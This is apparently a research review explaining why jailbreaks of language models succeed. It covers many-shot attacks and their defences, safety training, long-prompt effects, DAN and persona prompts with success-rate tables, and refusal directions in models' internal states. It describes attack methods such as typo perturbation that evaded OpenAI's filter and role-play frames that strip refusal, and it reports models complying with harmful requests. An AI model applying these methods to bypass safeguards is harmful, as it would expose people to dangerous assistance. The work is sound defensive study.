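The defence cut the success rate of a 32-example attack on a standard set of harmful requests from 63.5% to 4.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 39.5% to 3.5% on Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were already much harder to attack, and their rates fell from about 10% to between 4% and 5%. The rates stayed low on the models tested with up to 256 harmful examples. According to the automated judge, the defence also stopped two attacks that escalate over several turns of conversation.

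The paper gives two figures for Qwen's undefended rate with 32 examples. It reports 39.5% in one place, but elsewhere it reports that the rate climbs from 22.0% with 32 examples to 39.5% with 256. The improvement is large from either starting figure.

The explanation doesn't fit the result, however. Chen and colleagues write the total shift at the request as the harmful examples' push plus the safe example's push in the other direction. In a decoder, the type of model behind nearly all chatbots, attention is causal, so each token's internal state depends only on that token and the ones before it. A safe example placed after the request therefore can't change the request's states. Anil and colleagues relied on this property to save computation. They ran a long prompt through the model once and read off the NLL of every answer in it, since later text didn't affect those values.

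The placement test shows the difficulty. The safe example lowered Llama's rate only to 58.0% when it was at the start of the prompt, where it could affect the request's states, and to 42.5% when it was in the middle of the harmful examples. When it was at the end, where it could not affect those states, the rate was 4.2%.

So the defence must act later, at the positions where the model begins its answer. There, the model can attend to the harmful examples, the request and the refusal, and the refusal is the most recent. This fits the preference for recent examples that Dai and Patel measured. The defence also resembles prefilling in reverse, because the last assistant turn before the model's answer is a refusal.

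With the safe example, Llama evidently still responded to the user's real request and treated harmful and harmless requests differently, rather than just repeating that refusal. It solved 77.8% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 78.1% without the example, and its refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose only from 9.0% to 9.2%. Treating harmful and harmless requests differently would be hard if the many harmful examples had simply made the user's request look harmless.

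## Why does safety training delay many-shot attacks without ending them?

Anil and colleagues tried to train the model itself to resist many-shot attacks, rather than adding a refusal to every prompt. They used two ordinary kinds of safety training and two aimed at this attack. All four made the attack need more examples, but the model kept learning from harmful examples at about the same rate. Later researchers have flattened that learning curve, at least for prompts as long as those in the training data. Others have found that a long prompt can weaken refusal even when nothing in it is harmful.

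### What training changed

In the power law from the previous section, C sets how unlikely a harmful answer is after one example, and α sets how quickly further examples make it more likely. K is the floor that the negative log-likelihood (NLL) approaches.

Ordinary safety training mainly raised C and did not lower α. Anil and colleagues measured the NLL of harmful answers at several stages of supervised training on conversations, and again during reinforcement learning. As training went on, harmful answers became less likely in short prompts, but an attacker could offset this by adding examples. Reinforcement learning can also change how certain a model is about its next token in general, which would change the NLL even if the model were no more inclined to refuse. The researchers ran further tests to rule this out as the main reason for the rise in C.

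They then trained on the attack itself. For supervised training, they wrote harmless answers to many-shot prompts with up to ten examples, trained a model on them, and tested it with up to 30. C rose again and α hardly changed. For reinforcement learning, they took a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family and replaced the usual harmful requests in its training with many-shot prompts, again with up to ten examples. The result was the same, even when these prompts made up half of the training mix, and K didn't shift noticeably either.

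After enough supervised training, putting more harmless examples in the prompt no longer made a harmless answer more likely, presumably because the model already gave such answers without examples. Training can therefore flatten the curve for behaviour the model already has, but here it did not do so for harmful behaviour.

### How much delay a higher C buys

Suppose an attack succeeds once the NLL falls to some target T. Rearranging the power law gives the number of examples it needs:

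n = (C / (T − K))^(1/α).

With invented numbers and a target of 50:

| C | α | K | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0 | 16 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0 | 256 |
| 100 | 0.125 | 0 | 256 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 25 | 256 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 50 | No number is enough |

In the first row, C is twice the target, so the attack needs 2⁴, or 16, examples. Doubling C makes it four times the target and raises the number of examples to 4⁴, or 256. Halving α or raising K to 25 happens to have the same effect. To stop the attack at every length, a developer has to raise K to the target or bring α close to zero. At an α of 0.01, the attack in the first row would need 2¹⁰⁰ examples.

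Raising C can still be useful. If C doubled once more, to 400, the attack would need 4,096 examples. At about 340 tokens each, roughly the average in Anil and colleagues' longest prompts, that is 1.4 million tokens, more than many models accept. The researchers agree that a higher C might be enough for a model with a limited context window. But if an attacker halved C, for example by combining the examples with another jailbreak, the attack would need only 16 examples instead of 256.

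The size of the delay also depends on which formula is right. In the Bayesian account, making the model's bad component a thousand times rarer adds only a fixed number of examples to what the attack needs, about ten if each example doubles the component's odds. Under the power law, training multiplies the number of examples needed, which is much better for the defender. The two formulas fit existing measurements about equally well, so forecasts far beyond the tested lengths are unreliable.

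Arora and colleagues used their Bayesian formula to compare the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. On harmful requests and three personality tests, training had lowered the initial weight of the bad behaviour. With enough examples, that weight still rose until it levelled off near its maximum. Training changed where the model started but didn't stop it from learning the behaviour in context. Despite the different model and formula, this is much the same pattern as in Anil and colleagues' experiments.

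Arora and colleagues' experiments on small artificial models suggest that the amount of training may matter. They trained the models on sequences from five sources, then on only one of them. A little of this further training mostly changed the probability a model assigned to each source. More training also weakened the model's ability to imitate the other four, and larger models needed more of it before examples stopped bringing the old behaviour back. Arora and colleagues think that instruction training may leave harmful knowledge intact in real models because developers use so little computing power for it compared with pretraining.

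### What the unchanged slope says about the cause

The unchanged α fits the competing-objectives explanation well. In-context learning is a general ability, and refusal training did not weaken it. In the simple model from earlier, training strengthened the pull toward refusing (R), but the pull toward answering (A) still grew as the attacker added examples.

But the training prompts had at most ten examples, and the test prompts had up to 30. Mismatched generalization therefore also predicts that the attack would work on the longer prompts, which safety training had not covered. The shape of the curve might help separate the two explanations. If the lack of longer training prompts were the whole problem, harmful examples should have little effect up to ten and start to work after that. Anil and colleagues fitted a single slope to the whole range and report no such break, which favours competing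 objectives. This is only modest evidence, because a break would be easy to miss over so short a range.

### Training at the length of the attack

A better test would be to train the model on attacks as long as those used to test it. Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery, who had also worked on the original study, did this in 2025 for *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 conversations. Some were many-shot attacks with 8 to 65 examples, each attack ending in a refusal or a polite answer. In half of these attacks, invented labels replaced the model's own markers for user and assistant. The rest were ordinary conversations, to preserve the model's general behaviour, and a few number-sequence puzzles, to preserve its in-context learning.

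They then tested the model on new attacks from four sets of questions, two of which had supplied no training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether each answer was appropriate. With the longest attacks, which had 28 examples for the third set and 48 for the others, the share of appropriate answers was:

| Questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set used in training | 56% | 98% |
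| Harmful requests, second set | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful requests, third set | 79% | 96% |
| Questions that invite insults | 4% | 100% |

Training also changed the slope. On the second and third sets of harmful requests and on the insults, the NLL of the bad answer no longer fell as examples were added, and in places it rose slightly. On the set used in training, it still fell, but more slowly. Ackerman and Panickssery project that attacks from that set would start to work again at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. Training therefore delayed the attack on that set and seems to have stopped it on the other three, at least within the tested range.

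The training did little measurable harm. The model was as good as before at relabeling strings of ones and zeros, a task it could learn only from examples in the prompt. It also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous. However, the relabeling task resembles the number puzzles in the training data, so the result is weak evidence about in-context learning in general. Two AI judges compared the two models' answers in ordinary conversations and preferred the original model's by more than two to one. The trained model explained things less and used fewer lists. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that more varied harmless conversations in the training data would fix this.

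These results don't necessarily contradict those of Anil and colleagues, who tested prompts up to three times as long as those in training, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery stayed within the lengths they had trained on. They also used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and smaller models in the Claude 2.0 family learned more slowly from harmful examples. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their results mostly to the invented labels and say that without them, the training did not generalize beyond its own data.

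The later study shows that the slope isn't fixed, so in-context learning doesn't always defeat a model's training to refuse. That strengthens the case for a gap in coverage. Neither study trained a model on attacks with 50 examples and tested it with 500. Ackerman and Panickssery stopped at 8,192 tokens, which they took to be the model's context window, although Kim and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 models with up to 128,000. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that training on longer attacks would solve the problem if it reappeared at greater lengths. This may be true, but developers would then have to extend the training whenever they extended the context window.

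Invented labels made the attack stronger in Anil and colleagues' tests, but here they nearly eliminated it against the original, untrained model on all three sets of harmful requests. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that an 8-billion-parameter model can't work out what the new labels mean. If so, a more capable model might be easier to attack this way, as with ciphers that only larger models can read.

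### Results on released models

Meta had already used similar training on the Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes supervised training on safe answers that follow unsafe examples, and reports that this "effectively" neutralised attacks with up to 256 examples and caused little or no increase in unnecessary refusals.

Outside tests of the 8-billion-parameter model conflict with Meta's results. Before Ackerman and Panickssery's extra training, 48 examples drew bad answers to nearly half the questions in one set, and Chen and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 63.5%. Meta's published comparison covers only its 405-billion-parameter model, which may have learned more from the same safety data. Meta also ended its test prompts with a request unrelated to the examples. Anil and colleagues found that such a mismatch can defeat the attack when the examples all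 come from one narrow topic, but not when they are varied enough. Meta's test may therefore have been easier to pass if its examples were narrow.

Chen and colleagues tried two other training methods that use harmful conversations with several turns. These lowered the attack's success rate on the same Llama model to 28.0% and 25.0%. The more effective one also made the model refuse more harmless requests, with the rate rising from 9.0% to 28.0%. The comparison used only one number of examples, so the results don't show whether training raised C or lowered α.

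Attacks on newer models often start from a much lower success rate, but adding examples still raises it. With 256 examples, Chen and colleagues' attack succeeded 10.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3, and both rates had risen with the number of examples. The 2026 tests of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 described earlier found the same trend. Extra examples barely affected OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which is the clearest sign that a developer can greatly reduce their effect in a released model. The reason for its resistance is uncertain because OpenAI has not published its safety data.

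### Long prompts without harmful examples

A prompt with hundreds of examples is also very long, and length alone may weaken refusal. To separate length from the number of examples, Kim and colleagues filled the same 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples. The attack's success depended mainly on the prompt's length, but it didn't rise steadily as a power law would suggest. With instructions that encouraged harmful answers, success peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length.

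Harmless examples worked at least as well as harmful ones, especially on Llama models. Mixed topics had no consistent advantage over a single topic, contrary to what Anil and colleagues had found. The difference may be because Kim and colleagues took their examples from public datasets, which developers could have included in their safety training, whereas Anil and colleagues had a model write new ones.

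However, most of these prompts also told the model to play a malicious role. With a neutral instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was close to its maximum length. So in most of the tests, the harmless text was not the only thing pushing the model to answer. The role instruction was already doing so, and the length of the prompt seems to have made it more effective.

In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, harmful examples increased the attack's success more than harmless ones did, as in-context learning would predict. Instruction training reversed this, making the model more resistant to harmful examples but more vulnerable to harmless ones. Meta's training on safe answers after unsafe examples could have caused this by covering long runs of harmful examples but not long harmless prompts. Kim and colleagues don't test this explanation, but the pattern is what mismatched generalization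 would predict.

Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, left out both the harmful examples and the malicious role. They combined each of 80 harmful requests with long, harmless text on a related subject, and compared the results with a many-shot attack:

| Model | Request alone | With long harmless text | Many-shot attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | 45.0% |
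| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% | 50.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 54.5% | 12.5% |

The text contained no harmful answers, so the increases on Llama and Qwen can't come from learning a harmful pattern. On Gemini, harmful examples worked much better than harmless text, so content matters there. Mistral refused less often as the prompt got longer, but it became worse at carrying out the requests, and the attack success rate fell slightly. The many-shot attack did worse on Mistral than sending the request alone, so this version of the attack may not have been strong.

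Shah and colleagues also found that unrelated text affected Llama much less than related text did. This is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' finding that meaningless filler works. The malicious role in Kim and colleagues' prompts may explain the difference, since filler might weaken refusal enough to matter only when something else is pushing the model to answer.

Shah and colleagues suggest that related text draws the model's attention away from the harmful request and produces an input unlike those in safety training. In the A − R model, length would then lower R, whereas harmful examples raise A, so a many-shot prompt could do both. This would help explain why safety training on short prompts only delays the attack, because the refusal that training strengthens would weaken again as the prompt grew.

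The same weakness could matter even when nobody deliberately pads a prompt, because AI agents build up long histories of messages and tool results as they work. In early tests, Shah and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, was more likely to carry out a harmful task inside such a history than when asked directly.

### Does long safety data help because it is long?

If length creates a gap in coverage, long safety examples should help more than short ones. Huang, Liu and colleagues tested this in *LongSafety* (2024) with 17,000 training examples that averaged about 41,000 tokens. In some examples only the question was harmful, while in others part or all of the surrounding text was harmful too. They also made a short version with the same questions and answers but without the surrounding text. They mixed each version with an equal amount of ordinary long-context training data,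 so that models trained on either version would get practice with long prompts.

On a test of safety in long prompts, the short version raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 43.2% to 50.4%, and the long version raised it to 54.5%. Qwen2.5-7B went from 51.4% to 59.1% with the short version and 63.7% with the long one. Long examples helped more, as a gap in coverage would predict. But the short version produced more than 60% of the long version's improvement in both models, so much of the safety training carried over from short prompts to long ones. The choice of questions also mattered. Two widely used sets of short safety data, mixed with the same long-context data, raised the scores by at most about three points.

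On a separate test of short jailbreak prompts, Llama's safety score rose from 5.9 to 13.8 with the short training examples and to 33.7 with the long ones. If the long examples helped only by covering long prompts, they should have had no special advantage on this test. Perhaps learning to recognize a harmful request inside a long document also helps a model recognize one disguised in a short prompt.

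The improvement also extended somewhat beyond the training length. Huang and colleagues trained on prompts of up to 32,000 tokens and tested with limits of 64,000 and 128,000. All six models improved at both limits, but at 128,000 the gain ranged from 15 points for Qwen2.5-7B to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. The test prompts averaged only about 42,000 tokens, so many probably fell well short of the higher limit. The test was also multiple choice, and picking the safe answer from four options is easier than producing a refusal after reading hundreds of harmful examples.

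## Why does a persona such as DAN change what a model will answer?

Most of the long prompts that Kim and colleagues tested also told the model to play a malicious role, and without that role the models mostly kept refusing. A role can also get a model to comply in a short message with no examples. DAN is the best-known case, but a DAN prompt contains much more than a character, so it is hard to tell which part makes the model comply.

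### Where DAN came from

In late 2022, within about a month of ChatGPT's release, a Reddit user called walkerspider posted about DAN under the title "DAN is my new friend". The earliest DAN prompt that Shen and colleagues collected dates from January 8, 2023. Variants reached other Reddit forums and Discord about a month later and stopped spreading after October 2023.

The researchers found their 1,405 jailbreaks among 15,140 shared prompts and grouped them by similar wording into 131 families. The most typical prompt in the basic DAN family introduces a character who can do anything. DAN is free of harmless limits as well as OpenAI's rules, so it should also pretend to browse the internet and make up facts. The prompt also forbids DAN to break character. The user will point out any lapse, and DAN has a stock of points and loses some with each refusal. Each answer must begin with DAN's name.

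Later families added other techniques. Some prompts claimed to switch on a developer mode or told the model that its knowledge was out of date. These averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 for the basic family. Other prompts asked for two answers, one normal and one from a character who always took the opposite view.

### How well the prompts worked in 2023

Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of the 11 largest families and combined them with 30 questions on each of 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. They asked everything five times, which made 107,250 samples, and tested six models. Results for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 included:

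| Topic | No jailbreak | Average of 55 prompts | Best prompt for the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.7% | 63.2% | 100% |
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% | 100% |
| Physical harm | 11.3% | 60.3% | 100% |
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% | 100% |
| All 13 topics | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |

GPT-4 also averaged 68.5%. That figure overstates the effect of the prompts, because both models already answered more than 40% of the questions without them. The rows for fraud and illegal activity better show how much the prompts weakened refusal.

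### Three accounts of the effect

Wei and colleagues think DAN works through its dense instructions and the fixed opening it sets for the model's reply. If they are right, the character could be almost anyone, because the attack depends on how strongly the model follows the instructions. Giving those instructions more authority should then make the attack more successful.

Another account is that the model predicts what the described character would say. In pretraining, it learned to write dialogue for all sorts of people, and a reckless person's next words are likely to be reckless. *Blind Compliance* (Ackles and Whitson, 2026) adopts a related view from Shanahan and colleagues, that a language model has no true self and takes on different roles as a conversation develops. DAN would then be another role, not a hidden model that the prompt sets free. If this account is right, the character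 should affect the content of the answers even when there is no refusal to overcome, and a cautious character should make the model more cautious.

The third explanation is that the safety training data doesn't cover fictional or otherwise unusual framing. If so, a strange enough frame should weaken refusal even without a character who ignores rules, and training on one frame should protect the model only against that frame.

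The first account is a case of competing objectives, and the third is a case of mismatched generalization. The second could be either. Staying in character is part of a model's tendency to continue the text it is given, which can compete with its safety training. But safety training mostly teaches a model how the assistant should respond, and it may not carry over to the other characters the model can write.

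### Does the character itself matter?

In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) matched the persona to the type of harmful request. For each of 43 harmful categories, they used GPT-4 to invent five characters who would go along with a request in that category, such as an aggressive propagandist for disinformation, and to write three prompts for each character. With these prompts, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0.23% to 42.5% on GPT-4, from 0.23% to 35.9% on the open model Vicuna-33B, and from 1.4% to 61.0% on Claude 2. These rates are probably too low, because the automated judge missed about a third of the harmful answers in a hand-labelled sample.

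Many of the study's published questions look harmless. One asks the model to describe the roles of men and women in society. An ordinary chatbot can answer that without saying anything objectionable, but GPT-4 in character gave a sexist speech. Here the persona changed what the model said more than whether it answered, which fits the character account well. Since a model has no reason to refuse such a question, the study partly measured something other than jailbreaks.

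In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a persona produced a new refusal. GPT-3.5 normally wrote political campaign emails on request, but it declined when a jailbreak prompt gave it a character with a single, unrelated purpose, because writing them was not the character's purpose. They attribute such cases to poor prompt design. These cases help explain why jailbreaks lowered the success rate for political lobbying. An unfamiliar frame that only weakened refusal would not have this effect.

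Personas can also make models safer. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that giving a model the role of a safety monitor raised its refusal rate on a standard set of jailbreak tests from 53.2% to 70.9%. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B played a character that the user described as free of all restrictions, but declined when it was given the safety role.

All this evidence has the same weakness, because telling a model to play a character is itself an instruction. A model might give a propagandist's answers because it predicts what a propagandist would say, or because it obeys an order to sound like one. The paper on expert personas favours the second explanation, and attributes the safety monitor's effect to models prioritising the instructions that come first.

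### Do the instructions or the frame matter more?

Wei and colleagues tested a popular prompt about an unethical confidant on GPT-4, keeping the character and instructions the same but changing where they appeared. When they sent the prompt as an ordinary user message, it worked on none of their 32 harmful requests. When they put the same instructions in the system prompt, GPT-4 answered 53% of the requests. The instruction account predicts this difference, since models learn to give the system prompt more authority. However, OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to refuse this well-known text in user messages but not in system prompts, which would be a gap in coverage.

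The number of instructions seems to matter less than their authority. Across the 55 prompts in Shen and colleagues' main test, longer prompts were only slightly more successful, and the difference could easily be due to chance. An attack also doesn't need a character, since refusal suppression worked on some requests without one.

The best recent evidence about unusual framing comes from *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), which rewrote harmful requests as scholarly or literary exercises. In one type of exercise, the model had to settle a theological debate written in archaic language, and in another it had to analyse the plot of a science-fiction tale. Across 31 frontier models, the plain requests succeeded 3.8% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55%. Success rates for the five types of exercise ranged from 36.8% to 64.7%. Anthropic's models did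 best, but still gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the rewritten requests.

These prompts have a large effect without using an assistant persona that has thrown off its rules, so such a persona isn't necessary. But they change more than the framing, because they also bury the harmful request in difficult text, where a model may not notice it. A DAN prompt usually states the request openly. The exercises also give the model a demanding task, and Galisai and colleagues say they designed them to exploit both competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

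DAN's role-play frame may not be unfamiliar to a model. When Shen and colleagues mapped their prompts by meaning, most of the jailbreaks fell close to ordinary requests for games and stories, many of which asked ChatGPT to play a character. A model therefore gets plenty of practice at role-play. Any gap in its safety data is probably a lack of refusals during role-play.

### What developers' countermeasures reveal

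Developers had a strong reason to fill that gap, because the prompts were public. Wei and colleagues tested four popular role-play prompts in the spring of 2023, each on 32 harmful requests and one harmless question, whose answer was "unicorn":

| Character or frame | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | Did Claude answer the harmless question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character told to be immoral | 97% | 75% | 0% | No |
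| Developer mode | 78% | 53% | 0% | Yes |
| Developer mode with a scripted rant | 97% | 50% | 9% | Yes |
| Unethical confidant | 66% | 0% | 0% | No |

The prompt in the first row did just as well on a second set of 317 requests, with 86% on GPT-4 and 0% on Claude.

Claude's refusal of the harmless question suggests that its training against role-play had taught it to react to the form of the prompt. But Claude refused the question with only two of the four prompts. With the other two, the developer-mode prompts, it answered the question and refused nearly all the harmful requests, so it did not always react to form alone. One question per prompt is also weak evidence. Claude may have objected to playing an immoral character at all, whatever the user asked.

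Whatever Claude had learned did not protect it against attacks without a character. Splitting up the sensitive words in a request worked 59% of the time, and hiding the request among unrelated tasks worked 47%. The high success rate of persona modulation on Claude 2, a later model, suggests that resistance to famous characters may not extend to newly invented ones, although that study used different requests and a different judge.

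OpenAI's countermeasures give clearer evidence that the model reacts to a prompt's surface form. Shen and colleagues repeated their test on three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. The jailbreak prompts' average success rate was 68.5% in March and 67.1% in June, then fell to 10.3% in November. The share of questions the model answered without a jailbreak stayed at about 41%, so OpenAI had not simply made the model refuse more. The November version also refused to work out 1 + 1 when the question was placed inside jailbreak prompts that no longer worked.

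Shen and colleagues then introduced random typing errors into a tenth of the words. The best prompt's success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%, and the average from 10.3% to 27.9%. Typing errors don't make a character less objectionable or a set of orders more forceful, so the defence must have depended partly on the exact wording. The researchers suspect an undisclosed safeguard, which could have been a separate filter or safety training. Either way, the defence blocked familiar text without removing whatever made the prompts work.

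Something similar may have happened with GPT-4o. In *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a personality, tried to reverse it, and measured the result with personality questionnaires. On a scale where 100 means complete reversal, a DAN-style prompt moved GPT-4o by at most 2.3 points and DeepSeek-V3 by 81 to 92. But GPT-4o moved by 77 to 90 points when the researchers inserted question-and-answer pairs that implied the opposite personality, a method much like a short many-shot attack. GPT-4o could evidently change character, so its resistance to the DAN-style prompt probably had more to do with the form of the request. The test involved no harmful questions, so it measures whether a model adopts a persona, not whether the persona would then help with something dangerous.

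### One attack under two labels

Wei and colleagues classify DAN under competing objectives, as do Ackles and Whitson. Shida and colleagues offer their own compound role-play attack, tested in 2026 on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, as evidence for mismatched generalization. It has three parts. The model plays an authoritative expert, fills in a table that contrasts good and bad answers, and rates its own confidence in a fixed format. The researchers wrote ten prompts for each of seven harmful topics and reported these results:

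| Parts used | Topics on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Table | 1 of 7 |
| Table and expert | 2 of 7 |
| Expert and self-rating | 3 of 7 |
| Table and self-rating | 5 of 7 |
| All three | 5 of 7 |

In the main result, the success rate rose from 14.3% to 71.4%. Those percentages match one and five out of seven, so they seem to count topics rather than the 70 individual prompts, which makes the evidence weaker than it first appears. Adding the expert helped when only the table was present but made no difference to the best pair, so the strongest form of this role-play attack worked as well without the role. Shida and colleagues did not report results for the expert or the self-rating alone.

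The results fit both causes Shida and colleagues suggest, unfamiliar combinations and overloaded reasoning. To distinguish between them, they could have added equally demanding tasks of a kind that is common in safety data, or trained the model on some combinations and tested it on others.

The disagreement also comes partly from the choice of attack. DAN has no rules, whereas Shida and colleagues' expert has a professional reason to discuss dangerous subjects. A model might answer as DAN because it stays in character, and as the expert because the request now looks legitimate. An experiment could separate these effects by changing only the character, from reckless to expert to cautious, while keeping the prompt's length, format and rules fixed. If the unusual frame were responsible, even the cautious character should make the model less likely to refuse.

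### Old and new personas on recent models

The original kind of DAN prompt now seems almost useless against some leading models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested 7,826 harmful requests on Anthropic models and counted an answer as harmful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. Six fixed templates, one of them a DAN-style role-play, together succeeded on 0.17% of attempts with Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% with Claude Fable 5. The study gives no separate overall figure for DAN, but even if the DAN-style template had produced all 80 successes on Opus 4.8, its success rate would have been only about 1%. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 0.2% for Fable 5.

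Newly written framing succeeds more often. Franco also had another AI model rewrite each request once, using role-play, appeals to authority, hypothetical cases and other forms of persuasion. The rewritten requests succeeded 3.0% of the time on Opus 4.8, 0.4% on Fable 5 and 7.6% on the later Fable 5.1. A different model rewrote the requests for Fable 5.1, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Fable 5.1 complied most often when a request came with a plausible reason, such as a novelist's need for a violent scene.

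Safety training on the famous wordings would explain the contrast between fixed and rewritten prompts. But the rewritten prompts also give a reason tailored to the request, which may strengthen the model's tendency to answer. The rewriting method pools role-play with other kinds of persuasion, so it doesn't show how much a persona adds. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) comes closer to measuring that. It used an algorithm that repeatedly altered persona prompts and kept the ones that worked. A prompt developed on GPT-4o-mini reduced refusals by 70% on GPT-4o and by 50% on Qwen2.5-14B. Adding such personas to persuasive rewriting raised its success rate by 10% to 30%. The personas worked across models from different developers, so they probably exploit something more general than a gap in one company's safety data.

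Open-weight models remain much easier to attack with known prompts. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) gave an algorithm 70 known jailbreaks and let it learn which ones worked on each of 15 open-weight models. It achieved an average success rate of up to 97%. Because the algorithm could choose among many attacks, this result doesn't show that DAN itself still works.

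People who write jailbreaks have noticed the same decline. Ackles and Whitson examine a persona prompt that a jailbreaker wrote for Claude after finding that DAN-like prompts did not work on models that can reason about whether an answer fits their principles. The newer character has a detailed history and a strong attachment to the user, so refusing would be out of character. The jailbreaker published harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.6, but for the more recent Opus 5.5 relies mainly on a forged policy instead of a persona. These are the attacker's own reports and include no success rates.

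## Does the model still register the harm when it complies?

A model that complies with a harmful request may still have registered the harm in its internal states, the lists of numbers it computes at each token. If those states show no sign that the request is harmful, safety training may not have extended to that kind of input. If they do show one, the cause could be either competing objectives or a gap in safety training, because the training may never have linked harm to refusal in that context.

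Measuring signs of harm recognition and impending refusal separately helps explain why a model complies. If both are strong and the model still answers, something has probably outweighed refusal. If only the sign of harm recognition is strong, the tendency to refuse never fully formed, possibly because the link between recognizing harm and refusing is missing, or because the rest of the prompt suppressed refusal early on. Jain and colleagues found that their successful attacks all looked safe inside a small model, but they did not measure harm and refusal separately.

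### Separate directions for harm and refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a simple sign of refusal in open chat models. They averaged the internal states on harmful instructions and on harmless ones, at a token just after the instruction, and subtracted:

r = average state on harmful instructions − average state on harmless instructions.

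This difference, r, is called the refusal direction. The strength of any state h along it is the dot product h · r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Subtracting (h · r̂) r̂ from h removes the direction from that state. When the researchers did this at every layer and token, the models answered many of the harmful requests they had refused. Adding r made them refuse harmless requests.

A single direction is useful for controlling refusal but doesn't fully explain it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unsafe, too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, although pushing the model along any of them had much the same effect. Removing these directions left other components of refusal in place.

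The direction r is also hard to interpret, because the harmful and harmless instructions used to find it differ both in harmfulness and in whether the model refuses them. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by adding harmful instructions that models accepted and harmless ones that they refused. The models' internal states grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the instruction, and by whether the model would refuse at the last token of the full input, which includes the chat template's closing tokens. The researchers took a separate harmfulness direction from the earlier position.

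Pushing a model along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make it refuse, so Zhao and colleagues devised a test in which the two should have opposite effects. After a harmless instruction, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". It normally answered "No". Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". The change to "Certainly" is more informative, because a direction that only caused refusals would be unlikely to make a model agree. The unchanged "No" is ambiguous, because the refusal direction might just favour negative words. When a reader raised this point, the researchers replied that the direction mostly seems to produce refusal words.

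They also found that some jailbreak prompts weakened the sign of refusal and left the sign of harm strong. But a reading from one token can be misleading. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, readings along a harm direction depended mainly on which token ended the instruction. Two requests might therefore get different harm readings just because they end in different words or punctuation.

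### Role-play and the start of the answer

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) reduced this problem in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* by averaging over the whole request and matching requests closely. They took 920 harmful requests from two standard sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, and for each wrote a harmless request with the same topic, grammatical form and kind of output. They then put both versions into four role-play frames, which cast the model as a threat analyst, a military intelligence officer, a security tester simulating an attacker, or a historian of security breaches.

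The tests covered four open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Without a frame, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and the set of requests. With the frames, the average refusal rate fell to between 0% and 10.4%.

To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers subtracted the average state on harmless requests from the average state on harmful ones. Call this contrast r for plain requests and d for requests inside a frame. Their score measures how much of the original contrast survives in the frame:

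score = (d · r) / (r · r).

A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means nothing is left along that direction. In a two-dimensional example where r is (4, 0), the score is 12/16, or 0.75, if d is (3, 2), and 1.6/16, or 0.1, if d is (0.4, 1).

They calculated the score over the tokens of the request and again at the assistant-start position, just before the answer begins. They also separated requests that the model stopped refusing inside the frame from those it still refused. These are the AdvBench results for the three models that had both groups, averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers:

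| Where the contrast was measured | Refusal lost | Refusal kept |
|---|---|---|
| At the request | 0.75–0.80 | 0.74–0.83 |
| At the assistant-start position | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |

The fourth model, Qwen3-14B, refused no requests in any frame. It scored 0.76 at the request and 0.07 at the assistant-start position. On HarmBench, most scores were somewhat higher but followed the same pattern. So the models still treated harmful and harmless requests differently while processing them, but much of that difference was gone by the time they began to answer. The larger Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern, although the one frame tested on it raised the rate of harmful answers only from 2.5% to 34.2%.

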